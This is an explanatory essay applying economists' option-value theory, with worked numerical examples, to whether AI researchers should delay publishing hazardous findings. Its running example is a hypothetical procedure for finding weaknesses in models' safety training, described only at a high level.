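# The option value of delaying irreversible publication of AI findings

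## The argument for waiting before publishing

AI researchers sometimes find results that could help someone do harm. They can publish such a result at any time or never, but they cannot take it back once it is out. This is a reason to wait, since waiting keeps open the choice of whether to publish, and new information may show whether they should. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open option value, and since the 1970s they have worked out when it justifies delaying an irreversible decision. Writers on AI adopted a looser form of this reasoning around 2019.

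Suppose a laboratory has developed a new and very cheap procedure for finding weak spots in a language model's safety training, where odd wording gets the model to answer requests it should refuse. Safety researchers elsewhere would use it at once to find weaknesses to repair, but attackers might use it too. The procedure currently requires access to a model's internals, which developers have and most attackers on commercial systems lack. Nobody in the laboratory knows whether a determined attacker could adapt it to work through an ordinary chat window. The paper is ready to publish, but some months of testing would probably settle that question.

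The procedure is a finding, meaning a result, method or insight about AI systems that people can write down and pass on. A trained model is not a finding, although models get most of the attention. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic at first reserved its model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported similar worries about unreleased models at the two companies. But a company that sells access to a model running on its own machines can later cut that access off, which it cannot do with a method it has published.

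Withholding a finding means keeping it from the public while remaining free to publish it later. A laboratory that destroys its notes gives up that freedom, which waiting is supposed to protect.

The imagined laboratory is worried about a misuse hazard, the danger that a finding helps someone do deliberate harm. Nick Bostrom's broader term, information hazard, covers any risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, apply the term to biology, where they find that much information helps both defenders and attackers. The risk also depends on the form in which a finding is released. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, point out that ready-made software helps people with almost no skill, while detailed data or code helps people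 who have some. Even an announcement without details can do damage, because it may give an attacker the idea of automating the search for weak spots.

An acceleration hazard is the danger that a finding will speed up AI capabilities faster than safety can follow. It requires no attacker, since well-meaning engineers can cause it by building on what they read. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, uses its *Internal Infohazard Policy* to contain information that would hasten the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and it assumes that some of its own alignment projects will produce such information. A forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, accepts this worry as a likely good reason to keep some safety research private, but adds that a laboratory may also want the capability gain for itself. The imagined procedure could carry both hazards if knowing where training is weak also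 taught developers how to train more capable models. The laboratory would then also need to find out how the industry would use the idea, which would probably be harder because no internal test could show it.

### The argument in six premises

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, an article for Lawfare, law professor Crootof (2019) compares publication to opening Pandora's box. Research can always be released later, but "once released, it cannot be reined in". She adds that nobody can accurately predict how AI might evolve or how people might misuse it. She thinks these points together favour nondisclosure, but warns that a strong version of the precautionary principle, which treats a possibility of serious harm as reason enough to hold back, may paralyse research and chill the spread of beneficial technologies.

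Irreversibility and unpredictability are not quite enough to justify waiting. If the harms stay unknowable, the laboratory will face the same decision next year knowing no more than it does now, and whatever justifies silence today will justify it forever. That is very close to the paralysis Crootof fears. The case for waiting also requires an expectation of learning, which her short statement lacks. Delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance, according to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis.

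With the missing parts put in, the argument has six premises:

1. Nobody can undo publication.
2. The holder can undo withholding, by publishing.
3. Waiting brings relevant information.
4. That information could change the decision.
5. Waiting costs less than the information is worth.
6. The choice will still be the holder's to make when the information arrives.

If all six hold, the laboratory should withhold the finding for now and decide again later.

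The asymmetry in premises 1 and 2 resembles that of a white cloth, which anyone can dye black at any time but which takes far more work to make white again. The image comes from *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The freedom to act later is also a matter of degree. If a paper is delayed by two years, its benefits shrink and some occasions for using it pass.

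Premises 3 and 4 are about learning, but learning is a reason to wait only if it could change the decision to publish. The laboratory needs to know whether attackers could run its procedure through a chat window, and months of testing might teach it a lot about why the procedure works without answering that question. Even if the tests would answer it, a team that plans to publish regardless of the results, because it thinks defenders need the procedure anyway, has no reason to wait for them.

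Researchers who withhold information do not always learn more by waiting. Lewis and colleagues recount how, in 2013, researchers identified what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin and published their papers without its genetic sequence, because no antitoxin against it was known. The omission kept the sequence from bad actors, but it also left few groups able to work on a treatment. The reassuring evidence came from sharing strains of the organism with other laboratories, whose results contradicted the original reports on how far the sequence differed from known ones and whether existing antitoxins worked. This is one case from biology and cannot support a broad conclusion, but it is evidence against assuming that waiting is enough to learn more.

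Waiting also does harm, because safety researchers elsewhere go without the procedure and weak spots stay unfixed while the laboratory runs its tests. The harm from delay is everything the world loses when a finding that should be public comes out later. Premise 5 already implies premises 3 and 4, since information that could not change the decision has no value here. They are still worth stating separately because a laboratory can estimate the harm from delay correctly and still be wrong about what it will learn.

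Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook, and Crootof overlooks it in saying that research can always come out later. The finding may leak through people, theft or accident, or another group may reach it independently and publish first. Either way, the laboratory's test result arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. The premise can also hold in part. A small chance of a leak slightly reduces the value of waiting, while a near-certain leak eliminates it.

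Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that learning and control depend on each other. The option to postpone an act has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something, and what they learn has value only because they can still postpone the act.

### What the argument adds to plain caution

Ordinary caution is a reason for a laboratory to hold back a finding when the likely harms outweigh the likely benefits, or when the harms are too uncertain. On the second point, Lewis and colleagues advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for care, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. The argument from option value can support waiting even when publishing now looks good on balance. In the common form that MichaelA describes, people delay an irreversible act that they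 would approve of "if now was our only chance".

Suppose the laboratory's team thinks that attackers probably could not adapt the procedure, and that its benefit to safety researchers outweighs the remaining danger. If the team had to choose between publishing today and never publishing, it should publish. But it can also run the tests first and publish if they come out well. That keeps most of the benefit, though some months late, and avoids giving attackers a procedure they can use. Whether waiting is better depends on the size of the benefit, the danger and the delay. It can be the better choice even for a team that is optimistic about the finding and not averse to risk, since Fisher's result holds for someone who wants the best outcome on average.

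The possibility of waiting sets a stricter test for an irreversible act. In conventional cost-benefit analysis, as the OECD describes it, going ahead is justified if it is better than never going ahead. If waiting is possible, going ahead must also be better than waiting.

The same reasoning can also favor publishing. MichaelA advises a laboratory to go ahead if it thinks the finding is beneficial, expects to learn nothing that would change its decision, and does not expect circumstances to improve. Option value does not support a policy of never publishing, because an option is worth nothing if its holder will never use it.

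The argument for waiting, which depends on learning more before deciding, is easily confused with a separate argument about groups. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who each hold the same dangerous discovery and each judge honestly whether to publish it. The most optimistic of them in effect decides for everyone, so publication happens too often. Irreversibility makes this problem worse, but the problem would exist even if nobody ever learned anything new.

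A laboratory with no hope of learning more might still have a good reason to delay publication, because the world may become safer in the meantime. If the laboratory holds its paper until developers have repaired the weak spots, the delay reduces harm even if the team knew every relevant fact from the start. MichaelA counts both better information and better circumstances as grounds for delay, but the six premises cover only information.

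### Where the argument came from

Economists developed the theory by studying land use. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work, analyzed development that permanently destroys a natural area whose value is still unknown. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out a theory for firms considering investments they cannot recover, and Fisher then showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. Conservation writers use "quasi-option value" for the part of the value of waiting that comes from expecting to know more when choosing again. "Quasi" distinguishes it from another notion of option value, which is based on risk aversion.

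*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes abstain from publishing findings, or "merely delay" them, for security reasons. Several experts interviewed for Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) pointed to computer security as a model. Someone who discovers a serious flaw in a program generally tells its developers before the public, to give them time to fix it. By analogy, an AI researcher would hold back a harmful result until a countermeasure was ready. The question became a public dispute in February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2.

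The following month the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and other organisations, held a dinner with OpenAI to try out review before publication. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes how guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and considered whether to publish an advance that might have malicious uses. The hypothetical advances were in video synthesis, automatic discovery of software flaws, and conversation and reading comprehension. Each came as a package of paper, code, training data and trained model.

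Much of the panels' discussion bears on premises 5 and 6. Their list of questions included what opportunities a delay would lose. One laboratory's silence might hold back similar research by only a few months or years, since others could be making the same progress. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggest thinking about delay, and the defences it leaves time to build, where outright prevention is unrealistic. Several guests also doubted that anyone could keep a large development secret, and said that news leaks sometimes prompt a decision before an organisation is ready. There was little discussion of learning more about the finding while it stays unpublished, which is the main reason to wait in the economists' argument.

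After the dinner, the organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they call unscientific. One group held that openness remains the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. The respondents agreed that any restriction should follow common standards across the field. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suspect that most of these disagreements stem from specific beliefs about the world. A researcher who expects another group to release the same thing anyway will see little use in restraint, while one who thinks a delay leaves time to prepare defences may see a great deal.

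Much of this debate drew on a comparison with computer security, but *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cautions against applying lessons from other fields directly to AI. Someone who reports a software flaw usually knows who can fix it and can give them a deadline. The imagined laboratory is still finding out whether attackers could use its procedure, and nothing in its situation determines when it must stop waiting.

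## How far publication and withholding can be undone

The first two premises, that publication is irreversible and that withholding is reversible, are not quite true. A paper that describes a flaw may do little harm once developers have fixed the flaw, even though the paper is still online. A laboratory can publish a paper after withholding it for a year, but safety researchers will have worked without it for that year.

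How reversible an act is depends on how much of its effect would remain if the people who did it came to regret it and changed course. As MichaelA points out, every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, since nobody can change the fact that they did it. He illustrates reversibility with a campaign to get politicians to notice an issue. On a graph, one line shows how attention would rise without the campaign, and a second shows how it would rise if the campaign continued. A third line follows the second until the campaigners change their minds and stop, then falls back towards the first. The campaign is reversible to the extent that the third line returns to the first.

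An effect may disappear on its own, because conditions gradually return to what they were or because the same thing would have happened by then anyway, or people may work to reverse it. MichaelA expects the first to matter more, because the active reversals he could think of were either hard to achieve on a large scale or involved dubious conduct, such as misleading people.

Complete reversal is too strict a standard. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of an oil spill. Nobody will find every particle of oil, but the spill is still partly reversible, and at some point further cleaning is no longer worth the effort. Similarly, a copy of a published paper will probably survive somewhere, and the laboratory needs to know how much harm will remain as a result.

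### Recalling a published finding

Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, rarely delete them. arXiv, which carries much of the research on AI, considers each public version a permanent part of the scientific record, according to its help page *Submission Version Availability*. Withdrawing a paper creates a new version and leaves the earlier ones available. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) sets out a similar rule for biology papers, except in extraordinary circumstances. OSF, another host, removes the paper itself, but its guide *Withdrawing a Preprint* explains that the title, the authors' names and any reason they give for withdrawing remain.

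Withdrawal suits authors who want to warn readers about an error. It works badly for a finding that is correct and dangerous, because attackers could learn from the notice which old version to look for. Other people may also have made copies. *WithdrarXiv* (Rao, Young and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers for studying retractions. Someone who meant harm could have collected the same papers.

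Even if every server deleted the laboratory's paper, its readers would remember how the method works, and any of them could write it down again. Other researchers might have described it in their own papers, which the laboratory cannot withdraw. A language model already trained on the paper may still be able to explain the method to anyone who asks, because deleting the paper does not change the model.

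Limiting further harm from a publication is easier than undoing the publication itself. Suppose the laboratory publishes its procedure, attackers adapt it to work through a chat window, and the team regrets its decision. Developers could retrain their models on the weak spots that the procedure finds, or add filters that catch the odd wording. Later models might not have weak spots of that kind. Attackers would still have the paper, but it would gradually become less useful to them. These changes would not undo the harm already done. If someone used the procedure in the first month to get help with a fraud, a repair in the third month would not help the victims.

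### The claim, the method and the code

How much harm remains also depends on what the laboratory releases. It might announce only that a cheap search for weak spots works, explain the method, or release working code with a list of successful prompts. In *Information hazards*, Bostrom distinguishes the danger of specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a weapon's blueprint, from the danger of a general idea without the details.

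Code does harm soonest because it takes little skill to run, but it also becomes outdated fastest. The laboratory wrote it for particular models and software, and both change. Once the code stops working, attackers who cannot repair it can no longer use it. A website that hosts the code can also take it down, which prevents new downloads from that site but does not stop people who already have a copy.

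A description of the method takes longer to do harm than released code, since readers must write their own program and get it to run. It also stays useful longer, because a skilled reader can adapt the method when models change. It stops being useful only when developers remove the underlying weakness or the technique becomes obsolete.

A laboratory that announces its result but withholds the method while it watches the reaction still guides other groups, even if this seems the safest way to publish. Bostrom observes that the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Showing that something is possible can also make it more likely that somebody will try to replicate it and succeed. Before the announcement, a group considering similar work faces months of effort that may lead nowhere. Afterwards, it knows that a solution exists and roughly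 where to look, so it has more reason to start and to persist.

Nobody can take that knowledge back, even with a patch. The laboratory could try to persuade people that the procedure does not work, but that would mean lying, which is the kind of reversal MichaelA called dubious. The researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence in 2013 had the same problem on a smaller scale, since their papers still reported the apparent discovery of a new toxin.

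How much a claim reveals depends on what others already believe. A statement that a search needing few resources works adds little if most specialists already expect it to, but it may be the most useful sentence in the paper if several groups have tried such a search and given up.

A laboratory that has announced the claim can still decide whether to add the method, and later the code, but it cannot take back what it has released. Staged release depends on this order. Even the first stage is permanent, so a laboratory that wants to keep every choice open has to withhold the claim as well as the method and code.

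### What withholding makes permanent

Withholding should face the same test as publication. Suppose the laboratory waits a year and then learns that attackers could never have used the procedure. It can publish immediately, but safety researchers have lost a year they could have spent repairing the weak spots that the procedure finds.

Some of that loss will be temporary. Two years after publication, the field may have repaired the same weak spots and be about where it would have been without the delay. The loss is more lasting if the work has a deadline. MichaelA writes that delay reduces the years people can spend working on a problem before it is "too late anyway", either because a catastrophe has happened or because somebody has already solved it.

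Other losses come all at once. MichaelA warns that missing a window may make an action impossible, which is worse than a gradual decline in its benefits. Suppose a standards body decides this spring which tests developers must run before releasing a model, and will not revisit the decision for five years. A paper published in the autumn would be too late to influence the tests.

The team may also break up. If the two people who understand the procedure best leave, the laboratory will still have its notes, but it may be unable to finish its own tests or answer other researchers' questions. A temporary delay can become permanent withholding this way without anyone choosing it.

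### When both choices have lasting effects

Economists met the same difficulty when they moved from land to pollution. Arrow and Fisher studied a problem in which only development was permanent, so the prospect of learning more favoured leaving the land alone. The OECD chapter notes that in climate policy, both acting and waiting have lasting effects. Society cannot recover what it spends on controlling emissions or reverse the warming that occurs if it waits.

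Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the resulting tension for someone who expects to learn more. They might want to emit less today, in case the environmental damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control, in case they later find that the money was wasted. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises Kolstad's models as implying that faster learning calls for lower emissions now if society can recover the cost of its controls. If part of that cost can't be recovered, uncertainty can call for either higher or lower emissions today.

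Publishing a finding corresponds to adopting the climate policy. The help it gives attackers corresponds to the policy's sunk cost, and because the laboratory cannot take that help back, it has a reason to wait. The unrepaired weak spots and missed safety work that accumulate while the paper stays unpublished correspond to the pollution that builds up before the policy is adopted, and they are a reason to publish.

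Pindyck's (2001) *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* gives an example in which the benefits and costs of waiting nearly balance. A policy would end a source of pollution at a cost of $2 billion. In ten years society will learn whether the pollution does a lot of damage or a little, with even odds. If the choice were now or never, adopting the policy would bring a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting puts the cost off by ten years and leaves a 50% chance of never having to pay it. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 67 cents today, so waiting saves 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.67), or $1.33 billion. Waiting also allows extra pollution, which costs $0.824 billion for the ten years of delay and $0.419 billion for the chance that the damage turns out to be low and society lets the pollution continue. The savings exceed these costs by less than $0.1 billion.

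Pindyck then changes one assumption at a time:

| Case | Saved by waiting ($ billion) | Lost by waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution decays by 2% a year, no cost recoverable | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays by 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Society can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

Acting now becomes better if the damage from waiting lasts longer, or if society can undo most of the cost of acting. The second row slightly exaggerates the role of irreversibility, because slower decay also makes each ton of pollution do more harm in total. Under Pindyck's formula, slower decay doubles the policy's net benefit to $1 billion in the now-or-never comparison.

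For a laboratory, the second row resembles a delay that misses a rare chance to influence standards, and the third resembles a finding whose harm developers can mostly repair. The comparison is inexact because cancelling a climate policy also gives up its benefits. In Pindyck's example, society would cancel only if it could recover at least 62.5% of the cost. A developer who repairs a weak spot removes harm and keeps the benefit, since the repair is what the safety researchers wanted, so even a partial repair makes publication less regrettable.

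The two kinds of permanence still differ in extent. In Pindyck's 1998 model, information keeps arriving and society can adopt a policy to cut emissions at any time. Greater uncertainty then always leads to more delay. Adopting the policy commits society to the cost of cutting emissions for the whole future, while a short delay adds only the pollution of that interval. Pindyck cautions that the result depends on his assumption that none of the cost is recoverable, which may be extreme. Publication comes close to meeting that assumption when nobody can repair the harm. The length of a delay is a fair measure of the loss from waiting only if no opportunity expires in that time.

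The laboratory may not know whether developers can repair the harm. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considers someone developing natural land without knowing whether the change will be permanent. The right amount of development lies between the amount that would be right if the change were certainly permanent and the amount that would be right if it were certainly reversible. By analogy, a laboratory that is unsure whether the harm can be repaired should release less than it would if it were sure, perhaps the method without the code.

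Mäler also finds that the case for restraint holds less generally when people can restore the land at a fixed price per unit. The prospect of learning more can then justify either more or less development at the start, depending on its scale. Under a different assumption about how the cost of restoration rises, the case for restraint holds generally again. The possibility of repair therefore can't settle whether a laboratory should wait to publish unless the laboratory has some idea of what the repair would cost.

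### Two hard cases

Suppose the finding is a flaw in one company's chat model, and the company can patch it within three weeks of reading about it. The company runs the model on its own machines, so every user gets the patch at once. If the laboratory publishes and learns two months later that the flaw was worse than it thought, little is left to undo, because the flaw has already been patched. Attackers have had three weeks to use it, and they may have inferred that similar flaws exist. For most flaws this is a limited loss, but it could be a disaster if the flaw allows one very large harm, since three weeks may be enough time to cause it.

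If the laboratory withheld the same flaw for six months, anyone who found it independently could exploit it. The laboratory would do better to tell the company privately and publish once the patch is out. That three-week delay makes sense whether or not the laboratory learns anything more.

Now suppose the laboratory has found a way of ordering training data that lets developers reach the same capabilities with half the computing power. There is no flaw for anyone to patch. Companies that read the paper will use the technique in their next models, and other researchers will build on it. The effect of publishing will fade only if a better technique replaces this one or if another group would have found it anyway. If the laboratory comes to regret publishing, it will be able to undo almost none of the effect. A six-month delay would postpone cheaper training, including cheaper experiments for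 safety researchers, but the technique would probably be almost as useful afterwards. The contrast between irreversible publication and reversible delay therefore holds almost fully in this case. But the laboratory might learn nothing by waiting six months, since no internal test can show how the industry would use the technique.

The laboratory's search procedure falls between these cases. Developers can repair the weak spots it finds today, but attackers can run the procedure again on the next model.

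Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form. Nobody can recall a published finding, and some of its harm may outlast every repair, but the amount of lasting harm varies a great deal between findings. Premise 2 is true only of the decision itself, because the holder can stop withholding at any time but cannot recover what has already been lost through the delay. The asymmetry favours waiting when a mistaken publication would do more lasting harm than a mistaken delay. For the search procedure, this is probably the case if the delay is a few months of testing, but it may not be if the delay lasts until after a standards body has chosen its tests.

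## How the value of waiting is calculated

Whether the laboratory should wait depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. A mistaken publication might do far more lasting harm than a mistaken delay but be so unlikely that the laboratory should publish today. Economists weigh size and probability together in a two-period model, which Michael Hanemann combined in 1989 from the work of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) puts their work and that of Dixit and Pindyck into one notation. Traeger's decision-maker is considering whether to alter an ecosystem, but the model fits any irreversible act.

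### Two chances to publish

In the first period, the laboratory can withhold the finding (x₁ = 0 in Traeger's notation) or publish it (x₁ = 1). If it withholds, it has the same choice in the second period (x₂ = 0 or x₂ = 1). If it publishes, x₂ can only be 1, because publication is irreversible. Between the two periods, the laboratory learns the value of θ, which stands for whatever it did not know in the first period. For the search procedure, θ is whether attackers could adapt the procedure to work through an ordinary chat window.

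Suppose the finding is benign with probability 0.8 and dangerous with probability 0.2. On a single scale of benefit and harm, publishing a benign finding now is worth 10. Publishing a dangerous one is worth −30, after allowing for its help to safety researchers and any repairs developers make. Never publishing is worth 0. If the laboratory waits one period, publishing a benign finding is worth only 8, because safety researchers have gone without it in the meantime, while publishing a dangerous one is still worth −30. These figures are illustrative, and neither they nor the calculations that use them come from a published source.

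Publishing now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. The value of withholding depends on what the laboratory will be able to do afterwards, and Traeger distinguishes three cases:

| After withholding, the laboratory can | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| never publish, because the choice is now or never | Vⁿ(0) | 0 |
| publish later, knowing no more than today | Vᵖ(0) | 0.4 |
| publish later, knowing whether the finding is dangerous | Vˡ(0) | 6.4 |

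If a laboratory postpones publication but learns nothing, it faces the same odds in the second period. Publishing late is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 30, or 0.4, which is slightly better than never publishing. If the laboratory learns whether the finding is benign or dangerous, it publishes only if the finding is benign. That is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0, or 6.4.

The difference between 0.4 and 6.4 comes from the order of choosing and averaging. With E for the average over θ, and u₂ for the payoff in the second period, the two values are:

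Vᵖ(0) = max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Vˡ(0) = E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

In both lines the laboratory picks the x₂ with the highest payoff. (Traeger's formulas also include a payoff from the first period, which is 0 here.) Without learning, the laboratory has to pick one action for both possibilities, so it picks the one with the best average payoff. With learning, it picks the best action for each possibility, and the formula then averages those payoffs. Learning can never lower the result, because the laboratory can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done otherwise.

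Publishing now is worth 2 in all three cases. It leaves no later choice for new information to improve.

### The rule for publishing now

Cost-benefit analysis usually relies on the net present value (NPV), which here is the expected benefits minus the expected harms of publishing now, compared with never publishing. The NPV is 2 − 0 = 2. Because this is positive, a laboratory that considered only publishing now or never publishing would publish now.

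The value of waiting, 6.4, has two parts. The quasi-option value (QOV) is the part that comes from learning, Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0) = 6.4 − 0.4 = 6.0. The rest, which Traeger calls the simple option value (SOV), is the value of being able to publish later instead of never, even without learning anything. It is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0) = 0.4. Neither part can be negative, since the laboratory can ignore what it learns and does not have to publish later.

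Traeger's rule for an irreversible act then becomes:

Publish now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

In the example, 2 is less than 6.4, so waiting is better by 4.4. The rule includes the simple option value because a laboratory that withholds today loses only the part of the benefit of publishing that the delay removes. A team that left this term out would compare the net present value with the quasi-option value alone and would sometimes publish too early.

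How the 6.4 divides between the two parts depends on the assumed harm from publishing a dangerous finding late, which does not affect the decision. In Traeger's own examples, delay shrinks good and bad payoffs by the same factor. If a dangerous finding published one period late were worth −24 instead of −30, the simple option value would be 1.6 and the quasi-option value 4.8. The total would still be 6.4, because a laboratory that knows the finding is dangerous never publishes it and so never bears the late harm. A team can therefore be more confident about the total value of waiting than about how much of it comes from learning.

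### Two meanings of option value

Dixit and Pindyck define option value differently. Theirs compares the best the laboratory can do when it is free to wait with the best it can do when it has to choose now or never. Traeger writes the Dixit-Pindyck option value, or DPOV, as:

DPOV = max{Vˡ(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{Vⁿ(1), Vⁿ(0)}

Vˡ(1) and Vⁿ(1) both equal 2, the value of publishing now. A laboratory that is free to wait can obtain a value of 6.4, and one that must choose today can obtain 2, so the freedom to wait is worth 4.4.

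The quasi-option value of 6.0 is the value that learning adds, assuming the laboratory withholds the finding in the first period. Unlike the Dixit-Pindyck value, it includes no deduction for the delay.

Fisher argued in 1997 that the two option values are equivalent, as part of his case that the two theories are. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2003) rejects the claim and points out flaws in his proof. *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) finds that Fisher was right about some cases. The two values can be equal when someone who expected to learn nothing would also wait in the first period. They differ when that person would go ahead at once, as the laboratory would here, since 2 is more than 0.4. In that case, the Dixit-Pindyck value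 equals the quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delaying without learning. For the laboratory, the pure postponement value is 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 6.0 − 1.6 = 4.4, as before.

Changing only the probability that the finding is benign shows how far apart the two values can be:

| Probability benign | NPV | QOV | SOV | DPOV | Better choice |
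|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −2.0 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | Wait |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 | Wait |
| 0.90 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | Wait |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0 | Publish now |

At 0.70 the two values are equal, because without learning, the laboratory would never publish. At 0.95 the quasi-option value is still positive, even though the laboratory should publish at once. A laboratory that waited would benefit from learning, but by less than it would lose from the delay.

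A team that confuses the two values can count the same thing twice. The value of waiting already includes the quasi-option value. If the team calculates that waiting is worth 6.4 and then adds 6.0 for "option value", it gets 12.4 and counts the harm it hopes to avoid twice. The opposite mistake is to treat the Dixit-Pindyck value as a threshold that the net present value must exceed, when any Dixit-Pindyck value above zero justifies waiting. At a probability of 0.90, a team making this mistake would publish because the net present value of 6.0 exceeds 1.2. But the 1.2 is the value of waiting minus the 6.0, so the comparison counts the benefit of publishing twice.

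Comparing the net present value with the quasi-option value alone gives the wrong answer in the same row, since 6.0 is also more than 3.0. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) gives a similar example from Dixit and Pindyck. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now, and from the next period it will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of 600, while waiting to see the price is worth 773. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference, 173, so the investor should wait. The quasi-option value is 227, and someone who compared that with 600 would wrongly build.

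The finance paper concludes that the quasi-option value has little practical use because it needs a correction before anyone can act on it. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value gives the simpler decision rule, but thinks the quasi-option value explains more because it shows the gain from learning separately. This matters to a laboratory because, if most of the 6.4 comes from expected learning, the team should check that its tests are likely to produce an answer before relying on that figure.

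Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, correct a related mistake by the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who disputed that the quasi-option value is always positive. They reply that he confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative. In the table's last row, the quasi-option value is 1.5, but waiting is worth 0.4 less than publishing. They accept Freeman's point that nobody can estimate the quasi-option value separately and then use it to make a decision. It comes out of a decision analysis that already allows for learning.

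Arrow and Fisher wrote in their original article that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility lowers the benefits of acting, and the decision-maker then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs as usual. Publication is equally irreversible at probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95, but at 0.95 it is the better choice.

### Harm avoided against benefit lost

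The laboratory can also get 4.4 directly from the effects of waiting, without calculating any option value. If the finding is dangerous, waiting avoids a harm of 30. This has a probability of 0.2, so waiting avoids an average harm of 6.0. If the finding is benign, waiting loses 2. This has a probability of 0.8, so the average loss is 1.6. Subtracting this loss from the 6.0 of avoided harm gives 4.4.

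This form also shows how much repair matters. Suppose developers could fix most of the damage, so that publishing a dangerous finding were worth −5 instead of −30. Waiting would then avoid only 1.0 and still lose 1.6, so the laboratory should publish now, even though it still could not recall the paper.

Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a general version of this comparison for firms. In each period, an investor decides whether to commit to a project or wait. Waiting loses some output or makes construction more expensive, but it brings information that may show the project is bad. The investor should commit only if the loss from waiting exceeds the probability that committing now is a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the laboratory, the loss from waiting is 1.6 and the expected loss from committing now is 0.2 ×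 30 = 6, so by this rule it should wait.

This comparison depends on the 2 that a benign finding would lose through delay, not on the 10 it is worth now. If a benign finding were worth 100 now and 98 after one period, publishing now would be worth 74 and waiting 78.4, so waiting would still be better by 4.4. For a given loss from delay, the decision depends on how likely and how severe the bad news might be, not on how good the good news might be. Economists call this the bad news principle and credit it to the journal version of Bernanke's article (1983).

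*More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) points out that a firm collects the profits that follow good news whether it invested early or waited for the news. Those profits cancel out when the two choices are compared, so only what happens before the good news arrives can make one better than the other. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes now and one that publishes after reassuring tests both end up with a published, benign finding. The choices differ in the months of safety work lost by waiting and in what happens if the tests are not reassuring.

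A large benefit can still be a reason to publish now, but only because delay may lose more value. If waiting loses a fifth of the benefit, whatever its size, a finding worth 100 now is worth 80 later. Publishing now is then worth 74 and waiting only 64. In an example from Traeger, a project costs 1 and returns either 2 or nothing, with even odds, and a delay shrinks both cost and payoff by the same factor. Waiting is always better in this case. If the good payoff is 4, waiting is better only when a delayed payoff keeps more than two thirds of its present value. A team that says its finding is too important to hold back therefore needs to show that its importance would shrink with time.

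The principle can reverse a ranking by net present value. Bernanke notes that an investor may be right to start a project of small positive value while delaying one of enormous value. The finding worth 100, or 98 after a delay, has a net present value of 74, and the laboratory should wait. Suppose a minor finding is worth 1 if benign and −1 if dangerous, with the same odds, and loses half its benefit in one period. Its net present value is only 0.6, but the laboratory should publish it because waiting would avoid 0.2 in expected harm and lose 0.4 in expected benefit.

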